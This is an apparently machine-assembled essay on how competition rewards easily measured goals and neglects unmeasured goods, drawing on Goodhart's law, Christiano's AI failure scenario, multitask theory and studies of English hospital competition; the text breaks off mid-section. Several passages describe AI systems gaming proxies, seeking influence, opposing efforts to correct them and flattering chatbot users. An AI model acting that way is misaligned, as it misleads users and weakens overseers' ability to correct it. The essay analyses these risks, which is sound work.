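# Market competition and the neglect of goods that are hard to measure

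## The claim that competition rewards what can be measured

Parents choosing a school can look up its test scores but not whether its pupils leave curious or able to argue fairly, though most parents care about those things too. A head teacher who needs to fill the classrooms therefore has a reason to spend a spare hour on test practice, even if nobody involved is cynical.

The test score is a metric, a number that customers, investors, regulators or superiors use to judge a competitor. Curiosity is an unmeasured good in this example, something people value that the metric in use leaves out. An unmeasured good may still be measurable, and somebody could perhaps devise a decent test of curiosity, at some cost. The gap is the difference between what the metric shows and what people wanted it to stand for. Gaming means raising a metric in ways that do not improve what it stands for, or that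 harm it, as when a school encourages its weakest pupils to stay at home on test day.

Hospitals, car makers, social platforms and AI developers all compete on numbers of this sort, and the worry about what the numbers omit is older than AI. Its best-known form is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A test score tracks education fairly well while little depends on it, because the easiest way to score well is to have learned something. Once jobs depend on the score, people look for other ways to raise it. But the law is a slogan that leaves open how much worse the measure becomes, how quickly, and whether people would have done better with no measure.

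### Christiano's argument

The best-known version of the worry as it applies to AI is in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes what might happen if AI improves gradually while alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, stays unsolved. The first part, "You get what you measure", deals with goals that are easy to measure, and the second deals with AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

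In one of Christiano's examples, someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can use trial and error, keeping whatever kinds of persuasion work, or they can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action that produces the vote. Neither method is much use for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick, countable result to learn from. Helping him decide requires understanding why an action would lead to a good outcome. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime, and between improving the life satisfaction people report and helping them live well.

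The more easily measured goal in each pair already has an advantage. Machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to improve its score, would widen that advantage by letting people test a vast number of strategies. People will try to use this power by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for value to consumers or a low number of complaints for good policing. In time the proxies diverge from what they stand for. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining, and a powerful enough search will find those methods too.

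Christiano thinks that "for a while" people will recognise bad proxies, improve them and restrict the worst abuses. He expects this to stop working when the whole system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair directly. Repairs then require their own trial and error, and so their own easily measured objective. Some states may try to slow the process, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a time.

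The essay offers a mechanism and some illustrations but almost no evidence, and Christiano says its concerns are not new. He put the competitive step more plainly in the comments under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). He argued that organisations with easily measured goals tend to succeed and so come to control a growing share of resources. He was predicting a change in how much easier measurable goals are to pursue than other goals, not fiercer competition.

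### Selection, neglect and the trap

Three claims are bundled together here, and each could be false while the others hold.

Selection is the claim that buyers or superiors reward good performance on the metric. If parents ignore the published scores and send their children to the nearest school, the claim is false, even if head teachers believe otherwise.

Neglect is the claim that the unmeasured good falls in absolute terms. If test scores rise a lot and curiosity rises a little, that may be a missed opportunity, but it isn't neglect in this sense because curiosity hasn't fallen. Neglect is hard to check because someone has to measure what the metric left out, either later or by another method. Economists have a theory of when to expect it, based on multitasking, which means dividing effort among several tasks when only some of them are rewarded.

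The trap is the claim that a competitor who sees the gap would lose too much by unilateral correction, which means giving up some of its score to protect the unmeasured good without waiting for rivals. In a full competitive trap, all the competitors would prefer to correct the gap together, but each loses by correcting it alone. A firm that could do better without losing too much but doesn't care to is indifferent rather than trapped, though the two are easy to confuse. An agreement with its rivals would not help, because the firm does not want what the agreement would secure.

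### Is the advantage real, and does machine learning enlarge it?

Ngo disputed the selection argument, saying that easily measured goals win only where success depends on people watching metrics rather than on reality. He argued that a company that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues *sustainable* revenue growth, and that one that maximises short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long term. He did acknowledge a worrying exception where an organisation's survival depends on the favour of politicians who look only at the numbers.

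Christiano answered that making money, adding users and surviving over the long run are also easy to measure, and that firms do well precisely because their short-term measures blend into these long-term ones. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it narrows the claim. Ten years of profit will reflect many things that one quarter's profit misses, including the loss of disgusted customers. It will not reflect harm to people who were never customers, or harm that customers never trace back to the firm. Selection should do the most damage in those cases, and much less where buyers eventually find out.

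The part about machine learning is harder to defend. In December 2019, a critic on the forum where Christiano's essay appeared asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement. Machine learning at the time also did better with huge datasets than with small ones, and it was poor at learning causes. One could write an equally gloomy story around either limitation. Other readers replied that those limitations would probably fade as the technology improved. They thought that getting a system to do what people mean, and not only what they measure, seemed most likely to go wrong, though a reasonable person could have made a different forecast.

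Ngo also argued that a system that understands the world in detail does not need to proceed by trial and error. Developers could train it on tasks with quick feedback and then use it for slow ones, much as a person can learn the aims of an unfamiliar job from spoken instructions. Christiano agreed that such a system would know what it was doing, but he said that people still rely on trial and error when they choose among systems by their results, because they cannot see how the systems reason. He regarded how far training on short tasks carries over to long ones as an open empirical question, and he doubted that success there would imply success in moving from measurable aims to unmeasurable ones. His essay describes a world in which researchers fail to find techniques that work, but he thought they would most likely succeed.

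### Why would people not respond?

In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig developed the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the cheapest or best mix of things under linear constraints. He later tried it on his own diet, and *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) traces the story to an essay he wrote in 1990. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly.

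The forum critic argued that people generally apply a new tool too widely, notice where it produces nonsense, and stop. Computers, for example, spread through the economy after 1950 without making anyone forget about love or justice. The critic added that machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s, and that nothing much like Christiano's story was visible yet.

Dantzig had advantages that a competitor in a market may lack. The error was obviously absurd, and he could read the menu before he ate from it. Some of the systems that worry Christiano would act directly and make subtler mistakes. Dantzig also had no rival who stood to gain by drinking the vinegar.

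*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Sam Clarke, 2020), the fullest reply, puts that last difference close to its centre. It proposes five mechanisms that could stop a society from correcting course. The first is collective action, which is the trap again. A police chief who sees that the department's crime-prediction software treats some groups unfairly may still keep it, because dropping it would probably push up the reported crime rate and damage the chief's career. The second is lobbying by those who profit from the metric, and the third is honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, which is hard to settle while every clear number is improving. The fourth is dependency, as people lose the skills they would need to manage without the systems, and the fifth is opposition from the AI systems themselves.

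Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on Clarke's post, thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect a society to get stuck, and the others less important. If he is right, the record of hospitals and car makers can test only part of the argument, because a hospital league table can't act to prevent its own abolition. Shah also doubted the policing example. He was not sure that people, on reflection, would choose higher crime with only human bias over lower crime with a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point but worried that each such choice makes the next, more powerful system harder to refuse.

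Clarke's warning about CompStat raises the same difficulty. American police departments use CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' promotion and pay, so officers learned to under-report crime. By Clarke's account, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent in one year, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 per cent. His source is a podcast, so the figures deserve some caution. But even on the officers' estimate, crime fell a lot despite the under-reporting. Clarke suggests that cities may have ended up less safe than they would have been without CompStat, but we can't tell from these two percentages whether he is right. He worries less about the pressure on academics to publish, which he thinks does some harm but may do more good than harm, and he sees no clearly better system to replace it.

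### When pursuing a proxy does harm

Neth takes up the general question with a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. They built it for AI, but it fits a school just as well. The state of the world is a list of *n* features, each with a floor below which it cannot fall. True value depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Every feature uses up limited resources.

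Under these assumptions, maximizing the proxy drives every feature outside it down to that feature's floor. Suppose some omitted feature were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which could then go to a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neglecting a feature completely does not always reduce total value. In Neth's example, the features are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true value is *x* + *y*, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32. Someone who counts only happiness ends up at roughly *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a large loss if they started from 3 and 3, a total of 6, but a small gain if they started from 2 and 2, a total of 4, even though all the beauty has gone.

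The same arithmetic illustrates what a rule might do. If *y* is not allowed to fall below 2, the pursuit of happiness stops at *x* = 4. The total is then 6, the same as at the start, when *x* and *y* were both 3. But enforcing a minimum level of beauty requires someone who can recognize it.

Neth's own condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is now above its floor, and that reducing it to the floor would make things worse than they are today, whatever happened to the other features. He finds this plausible for much of the world, and it probably is. But the result concerns where a relentless optimiser ends up, not how fast it gets there, so moderate optimisation of a decent proxy could still do good for years. The result also assumes that the features compete for resources. Where the same work produces both the measured and the unmeasured good, neither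 has to fall.

Two obvious remedies are to change the proxy when it starts to fail or to stop optimizing for it when things get worse. Both require someone to notice that true value is falling while the metric rises, which Neth thinks is hard in general. His model also has no rivals, so the decision-maker can stop at will. Under competition, a school that puts less effort into raising test scores may lose pupils to a nearby school that doesn't.

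### Counterforces, and what to ask of a case

A counterforce is anything that penalizes competitors for neglecting the unmeasured good, and there are four to look for. Reputation penalizes neglect later, when it becomes known and drives away customers, staff or investors. Consumer demand acts at the point of purchase, if buyers want the unmeasured good for itself and can tell, at least roughly, who supplies it. Regulation allows a public authority to set a minimum standard, punish gaming of the metric or change the metric. Rivals can also agree to accept lower scores together, so that none of them loses ground by going first.

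Judging a particular case requires knowing what the metric measured and what it left out, who found the gap, and who tried to correct it and what they lost in money, customers or rank by trying. Who found the gap matters because customers cannot punish what only an auditor with special equipment could have seen. If a competitor corrected the gap alone and lost little, that is evidence against the trap. If nobody tried, the trap remains untested, however bad the neglect.

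## Multitask theory and why effort moves to the measured task

When a school starts to reward test scores, whether curiosity falls depends on what teachers give up to raise the scores. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the standard account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, while Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by results to neglect creative thinking and drill the basic skills that appear in exams.

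Earlier economic models could not capture the opponents' worry because the worker in them had only one task. A bonus could make that worker try harder and make their income less certain, but it could not pull effort away from anything else. The models also did not explain why so many jobs carry a fixed wage even where the employer has a decent measure of output.

### The 1991 model

A teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The employer cannot observe either kind of effort, but it sees a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error from causes such as poor sleep or lucky guesses. It has no information about t₂. The teacher earns a fixed wage β plus a bonus of α₁ for each point, or α₁x + β.

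Effort also has a private cost to the teacher, C(t₁, t₂). The teacher puts effort into basic skills until one more unit costs what the bonus pays for it. Thinking skills earn no bonus, so the teacher works on them only up to the point where more effort would become a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this point lies above zero, because people enjoy some of their work and will do some of it unpaid.

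The tasks are substitutes if an extra hour of test practice makes the next hour of discussion more tiring, and complements if it makes that hour easier. If they are substitutes, a bigger bonus leads the teacher to put more effort into test practice, which makes discussion more tiring. The teacher then does less discussion, even though the reward for it hasn't fallen.

As long as the teacher does some of both, the employer's best bonus is:

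α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each kind of effort rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in the test score.

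The numerator is the net gain from drawing one more unit of effort into basic skills. That unit is worth B₁, but it displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills, each worth B₂. The denominator reduces the bonus because a teacher who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck. If C₁₂ is zero, effort on one task doesn't displace effort on the other, so the bonus for each can be set separately.

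If thinking skills are valuable enough, or easily enough displaced, the numerator becomes negative, and the formula implies fining teachers for good results. But if teachers can lower the scores at no loss to themselves, a fine only produces worse scores, and the employer does best with no bonus. A zero bonus can be best even when the test is perfectly reliable (σ₁² = 0), so a better test of basic skills would not justify a bonus. The bonus must also be zero if the teacher cares only about total hours and not how they are divided, because any positive bonus then leads the teacher to spend every hour on basic skills.

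Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the case for a fixed wage most starkly with the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous or attends to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor does neither. The contractor is happy to work up to some number of hours. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how those hours are spent and so follows the owner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality gives the contractor a reason to spend them all on speed. The case for a fixed wage holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

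Multitask theory would explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial jobs are more standardised, and their buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and so void any deadline.

Their evidence on sales staff is better. Studies by Anderson and Schmittlein found that electronic components firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when they had trouble measuring what each person sold. That difficulty predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers examined. This fits the theory if salespeople also build goodwill, which nobody can measure, and if employees earn lower commissions than independent agents.

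Fast-food chains illustrate how ownership affects incentives. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept everything else, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant usually had no explicit incentive pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's interpretation, the franchisee can safely have the stronger incentive because the franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so loses money if the restaurant deteriorates. A firm in a market is in much the same position, provided that neglect eventually lowers the value of something it owns, such as its reputation.

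An employer can also avoid the problem by splitting the job. One teacher could teach basic skills and be eligible for a bonus, while another teaches thinking skills for a fixed wage. Or the employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that raise their scores in ways their designers did not want.

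### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not data. A worker chooses measured effort e₁ and unmeasured effort e₂ to maximize

b·e₁ + m·e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − 0.5·e₁·e₂

where b is the bonus and m is the worker's pride in the unmeasured task, set at 1. The last term makes the tasks substitutes. The worker stops when one more unit of either effort costs as much as it brings, which gives e₁ + 0.5·e₂ = b and e₂ + 0.5·e₁ = 1. Solving the pair gives e₁ = (b − 0.5)/0.75 and e₂ = (1 − 0.5·b)/0.75. Suppose that society values the result at e₁ + 3·e₂.

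| Bonus b | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who looked only at measured effort would think the bonus had worked. A bonus below 0.5 changes nothing, because the worker still prefers the task that brings pride, so a fixed wage already gives the highest value in the table. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also supports a fixed wage, since its numerator is negative (1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5).

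The fall in value depends on the weight of 3. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, so society loses only if it values a unit of unmeasured effort more than twice as much as a unit of measured effort. With equal weights, value would rise from 1 to 1.33 to 2 over the same three bonuses even as the unmeasured work disappeared, much as the total in Neth's example could rise after all the beauty had gone.

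### Who sets the bonus when there are rivals?

The employer in the 1991 model chooses the bonus and bears the consequences, so it would pay the worker in the table a fixed wage. It would pay a harmful bonus only by mistake. For competition to trap employers into paying such a bonus, an employer who understands this must have some reason to pay it anyway.

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models rivalry between employers for talented staff. In the model, workers produce measured output through talent and effort, and employers cannot tell in advance who has the talent. Workers also do unmeasured work, such as helping colleagues or making long-term investments, because they care about it. A higher bonus shifts effort from unmeasured to measured work, and the bonus that best balances the two is called y*.

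An employer without rivals sets the bonus at y* for talented workers and lower for everyone else. The lower bonus makes the other contract less attractive to talented workers, so the employer can pay them less to keep them from taking it. When many employers compete, they instead raise the bonus for talented workers above y*. A bonus is worth more to these workers because they earn it on their talent as well as their effort, so an employer can attract them and deter others by combining a high bonus with a low fixed wage.

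Extending the earlier illustration shows the size of the effect. Effort costs and pride stay the same, the employer gains 2 from each unit of either kind of effort, and talent adds a third of a unit to a worker's output. The best bonus is 1, and everybody puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Under perfect competition, if talented workers are few enough for the market to settle, their bonus is 1.5. Their effort on the measured task doubles to 1.33, and their effort on the unmeasured task halves to 0.33.

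An employer who went back to a bonus of 1 and raised the fixed wage enough to keep its talented staff would also attract less talented applicants, and lose money on them. An employer therefore cannot correct the problem alone, even though the neglected work benefits the firm itself. Any harm to outsiders would make the problem worse. Workers have reason not to want a correction, because they gain as competition for them increases, the talented ones most. But once bonuses have passed y*, employers lose more than workers gain, so total value is highest at a moderate level of competition. If the measured task is the only one the employer values, this result no longer holds and perfect competition is efficient.

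In the basic model, a legal cap on bonuses at y* restores the best outcome. Bénabou and Tirole doubt that this would work as easily in practice. Employers could compete by offering other benefits, such as time to sit on other companies' boards, and these may be so wasteful that the cap leaves talented workers worse off and nobody better off. A small tax on total pay always helps in their model. Collusion among employers brings back the distortion that a single employer creates, with incentives that are too weak and lower pay. The record of antitrust law and industry agreements can therefore be used to test whether rivals who coordinate to protect quality also weaken incentives and lower pay.

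There is decent evidence that bonuses sort workers. The economist Edward Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, after it switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. Productivity rose by 44 per cent, according to *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2013), an earlier presentation of the work. About half of the rise came from the same people working harder and half from changes in who joined and who left. This supports the sorting step, but not the claim that rivalry leads to neglect. For that claim, Bénabou and Tirole rely more on the history of investment banks, which were losing staff to hedge funds while the banks' own trading grew from under 20 per cent of revenues in 1998 to 45 per cent in 2006. Banks had other reasons to trade in those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

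### What buyers can see

Customers can shape firms' effort as an employer shapes a worker's, because they reward a low price, which they can usually see, and reward quality only as far as they can judge it. Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition when Price and Quality are not Perfectly Observable*, model an industry in which firms choose both price and quality, and customers search among sellers but observe price and quality imperfectly. A clearer view of prices can leave people worse off, because price competition may become so much fiercer than quality competition that firms choose far too little quality.

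In the illustration, clear prices raise *b* but not the reward on the other task. A firm that spends more on quality has to charge more, so it loses customers who notice the higher price and gains few who notice the improvement. Dranove and Satterthwaite's result need not always hold, and they find that better information about quality can also raise or lower welfare. English hospitals offer a test of the idea because they have competed under both negotiated and fixed prices.

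If buyers can't judge quality at all, the market may disappear. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how this can happen with used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so every car sells at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it.

In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and a buyer will pay no more than 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, the average quality falls to 0.375, and a buyer will pay only about 0.56. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth only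 three quarters of *p* to buyers, so no car is sold.

In Akerlof's example, unlike in the multitask models, nobody chooses how good to make a car. But Akerlof argues that when buyers judge by an average, sellers also have a reason to offer poor goods. If one seller improves quality alone, that seller pays for it, but most of the benefit goes to rivals because the average rises for the whole group.

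Used-car markets do exist, and Akerlof says he chose the example because it is easy to follow, not because it is realistic. He lists some of the arrangements that keep such markets working. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a licence certifies some minimum of skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. He suggests that chain restaurants gather along highways, where customers are strangers to the area and will settle for a known hamburger, while locals can usually find somewhere they like better. Of the later cases, privacy is probably the closest to his extreme, since customers rarely learn what a company does with their data and so have little to retaliate against.

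### When competition should do no harm

The clearest exception is complementary tasks, where effort on one makes the other easier. Changing the sign of the last term in the illustration represents this case. Raising the bonus from 0.5 to 2 then lifts measured effort from 1.33 to 3.33 and unmeasured effort from 1.67 to 2.67, even though the metric is as incomplete as before. Where researchers have tracked results left out of the published report cards for surgeons, nursing homes and schools, their findings can show whether effort on the measured tasks helps or hurts the others. AI leaderboards raise a similar question, because work that lifts a model's public score may or may not make it better at other tasks.

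Strong motivation delays the loss of unmeasured effort but does not prevent it. If the worker's pride doubles to 2, a bonus of 1 leaves unmeasured effort unchanged at 2, but a bonus of 2 reduces it to 1.33 and a bonus of 4 eliminates it. Each further unit of bonus displaces as much effort as it did when pride was lower, though from a higher starting point. AI developers' safety pledges are a test of this prediction, if the people who made them meant them and the rewards for breaking them have grown since.

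The simple models hold pride constant, but competition might weaken it. Bénabou and Tirole's 2013 presentation describes two laboratory experiments with different results. In Falk and Szech's market, each trade led to the death of a mouse, and people who traded repeatedly became less concerned about such harm. In Bartling and Weber's experiment, traders could choose a cheaper product that harmed a third party or a costlier one that did not. About 45 per cent traded the costlier product, and more competition among sellers did not weaken this restraint.

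Theorists also disagree about whether competition erodes ethics. Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The morality of markets*, argue that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, though it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. In their model, suppliers behave well partly from conscience and partly because some customers will pay more for good behaviour. Ponthière and Stevens, in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, reply that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and so produce too few moral actions. The critics have the stronger case for unmeasured goods, because Dewatripont and Tirole's argument relies on customers seeing the good behaviour. Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) also allow, in their earlier draft *Incentives and Ethics*, that more competition makes unethical behaviour more likely where suppliers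 cannot set their own fees, as in much of medicine.

Repeat purchases help protect quality when customers learn from experience and the seller would lose profit if they left. Rasmusen and Perri, in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?*, explain this condition through an older model by Klein and Leffler. A firm keeps its promises about quality if the profit from returning customers exceeds what it would gain by cheating them once. Suppose cheating saves £5 and a loyal customer will come back nine more times. At a margin of £1 a sale, cheating would lose the firm £9 of future profit, so it keeps its promise. If competition has driven the price down to cost, the firm loses nothing when the customer leaves, so it gains by cheating. Customers therefore need to pay more than cost to keep a seller honest, and Rasmusen and Perri add that they must know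 the seller's costs to judge whether the price is high enough.

Social platforms and chatbots are a hard test of this condition. People return to both constantly, but they may do so out of a habit they regret or because they like being flattered. In those cases, the repeat business that ought to give companies every reason to look after their users instead rewards companies for neglecting them.

Some goods that are hard to measure at first become observable later, and an employer can then reward them with deferred pay. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to a firm that combines a yearly bonus with deferred pay, each tied to an imperfect measure of a different kind of work. In this version, competition pushes both rewards too high for talented workers. The noisier the measure of long-term work, the more the balance shifts towards the yearly bonus. If the noise is large enough, long-term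 effort falls, which would not happen with a perfect late measure. Researchers can test a version of this with online reviews, which let buyers learn before a purchase what earlier buyers discovered only afterwards. In European car testing and in the growth targets of Chinese officials, authorities changed the measure after the gap between it and what it was meant to capture had come to light. Researchers can therefore check whether behaviour followed the new measure and how much damage had been done by then.

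## English hospitals under two kinds of competition

English hospitals have competed under two different sets of rules, which is about as close to an experiment on this question as a real industry is likely to get. The National Health Service (NHS) pays for treatment out of taxes and charges patients nothing, so its hospitals compete only when a government makes them. A Conservative government did so in 1991 and let hospitals bargain over price. Labour discouraged that competition after 1997, then introduced another kind in 2006, in which prices were fixed centrally and patients could choose their hospital. Economists judged both reforms mainly by how many heart-attack patients died soon after admission, and the first studies found opposite effects for the two reforms.

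### Bargaining over price, 1991–97

Before the 1991 reform, local health authorities ran the hospitals in their areas. The reform turned hospitals into separate public bodies, called trusts, which had to win annual contracts from buyers. Some buyers were health authorities, and others were family doctors who had volunteered to hold a budget for their own patients. These doctors could keep any savings they invested in their practices, so they had a reason to shop around. Patients had little say, because they could not easily change their health authority or family doctor.

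Buyers could compare prices and waiting times but not death rates, which the government first published for individual hospitals in 1999. Survival therefore went unmeasured, even though administrative records contained the data needed to measure it. Trusts had to set prices equal to average cost, and a deficit counted as a failure of management. A trust that spent more on cardiac care would have had to charge more for something its buyers couldn't see. Dranove and Satterthwaite's model predicts too little quality in these conditions.

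In *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2000) used the newly published figures to compare hospitals that had many rivals within reach with those that had few. They counted the rivals that patients could have travelled to, because good hospitals draw patients from further away, which would distort a measure based on actual journeys. In the 2004 version, they averaged each hospital's deaths over three years to smooth out chance variation.

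Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates, but the difference was small. The death rate was 0.01 higher at a hospital three quarters of the way up the range of competition than at one a quarter of the way up, a difference of about 20 per cent of the standard error of those rates. Because the data cover a single point in time, other explanations are possible. Hospitals with many rivals tend to be in inner cities, where patients are poorer and sicker, and rural hospitals may have been sending their hardest cases to city teaching hospitals all along. The economists adjusted for these differences as far as their data allowed.

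*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) had a better design because it followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, while policy changed. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If city hospitals had more deaths only because their patients were sicker, the difference in death rates should not have changed with policy. An earlier version (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) used three measures of competition, each based on the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. By all three, the difference in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height.

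Waiting times, by contrast, fell where competition was stronger. The 2008 study concludes that competing hospitals cut quality that buyers couldn't see in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see. Multitask theory predicts this when the tasks are substitutes, but the economists inferred that hospitals diverted effort from the two results and did not observe a hospital moving staff or money from one task to the other.

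Treatment for heart attacks improved throughout the decade, so deaths in competitive areas could rise relative to other areas and still fall in absolute terms. The 2003 version estimated that, over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition exceeded the lives saved by better technology. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, describe the published result more mildly, as a slower decline in deaths in competitive areas. On that description, survival may have kept improving everywhere, in which case the 1990s would be an example of lost progress rather than neglect in the strict sense.

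Heart attack care is also only part of what a hospital does. The 2003 version acknowledged that hospitals might have let emergency care slip, since ambulance patients don't shop around, while improving the services for which buyers did. Overall quality could then have risen. It is also unclear how much pressure the market put on hospitals. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, report a near-uniform consensus that it never gave them much financial reason to change. If that is right, it is odd that competition had a visible effect on deaths. Managers may have feared losing contracts more than the consensus implies, or something else may have changed in the cities at about the same time.

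### Fixed prices and a choice of hospital, 2006

The Labour government that took office in 1997 kept the split between buyers and hospitals but wanted the two to cooperate. It began to change course in 2002. The King's Fund's *Understanding New Labour's market reforms* (2011) says one aim of the new policy was to improve quality, particularly in planned treatment, through competition at fixed prices.

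The policy had two main parts. The first was Payment by Results, which paid hospitals a set price for each type of case. The government phased it in from 2003 and applied it to almost all hospital care by 2006. The second was patient choice. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of four or five hospitals. A new booking system showed how far away each hospital was and how long its patients waited, and from 2007 a public website added death rates and infection rates. By 2006 the set prices accounted for over 60 per cent of hospital income, so a hospital that lost patients also lost income.

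In standard theory, hospitals compete on quality when prices are fixed. If the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, each extra patient brings in a surplus, and hospitals can attract patients only by offering better or quicker care. The theory predicts that they will keep improving until the surplus is gone.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) is the best-known evaluation of the reform. Propper had also worked on both studies of the 1990s. The reform reached every hospital in England at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But hospitals faced different amounts of competition, because the right to choose meant little to patients with only one hospital within reach. The study therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in death rates at hospitals with many rivals with the change at hospitals with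 few. Suppose death rates fell by three percentage points in the first group and two in the second. The estimated effect of competition would be the one-point difference, assuming that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of the hospitals that serve an area. The index is 1 if one hospital treats everybody and 0.5 if two split the patients equally, so a lower number means more competition. They calculated it for neighbourhoods of about 7,000 people, using the hospitals that patients would be expected to choose given distance and similar factors. They then compared 2003 with 2007 at 162 hospitals, or about 125 for heart attacks, because they left out hospitals with few such cases.

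A 10 per cent fall in the index went with a 2.46 per cent fall in heart-attack deaths. Average heart-attack mortality was 13.2 per cent, so the reduction was about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one life a year at a typical hospital. Deaths from all causes also fell, but by a smaller proportion. Patients spent 2.5 per cent less time in hospital, or under an hour of an average 1.2-day stay. Neither total spending nor spending per admission changed detectably.

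Heart-attack deaths within 30 days fell even when the count included deaths outside hospital, which suggests that stays were not shorter because hospitals were sending people home to die. The same analysis run on data from 2001 and 2003, before the main reforms, found no effect. Hospitals with low death rates in 2003 also went on to gain more patients than hospitals with high ones. There was no effect on waiting times or on rates of MRSA, an infection that patients can catch in hospital. Waiting times had already fallen a long way under an earlier government campaign, which may have left little room for improvement.

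The result depends on the statistical adjustments. Without controls for factors such as patients' age and sex, local health and staffing, the estimate for heart-attack deaths in hospital falls by more than half and can't be distinguished from zero, though the estimate that includes deaths elsewhere is less affected. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the published version of the study (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. The economists valued the lives saved in 2007 at almost $500 million.

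Cooper and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a different method. They used records of 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008 to look for a change in the trend after mid-2006. Deaths had been falling at similar rates in more and less competitive areas, but then began to fall faster in the more competitive ones. Mortality fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas one standard deviation higher on the competition index. The corresponding figure in the 2010 study is 0.33.

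### Why would heart-attack patients benefit?

Hospitals compete for planned operations such as hip replacements. Heart attack patients don't choose their hospital, and the ambulance generally takes them to the nearest one. Critics asked how letting patients choose where to have planned operations could have saved the lives of heart attack patients.

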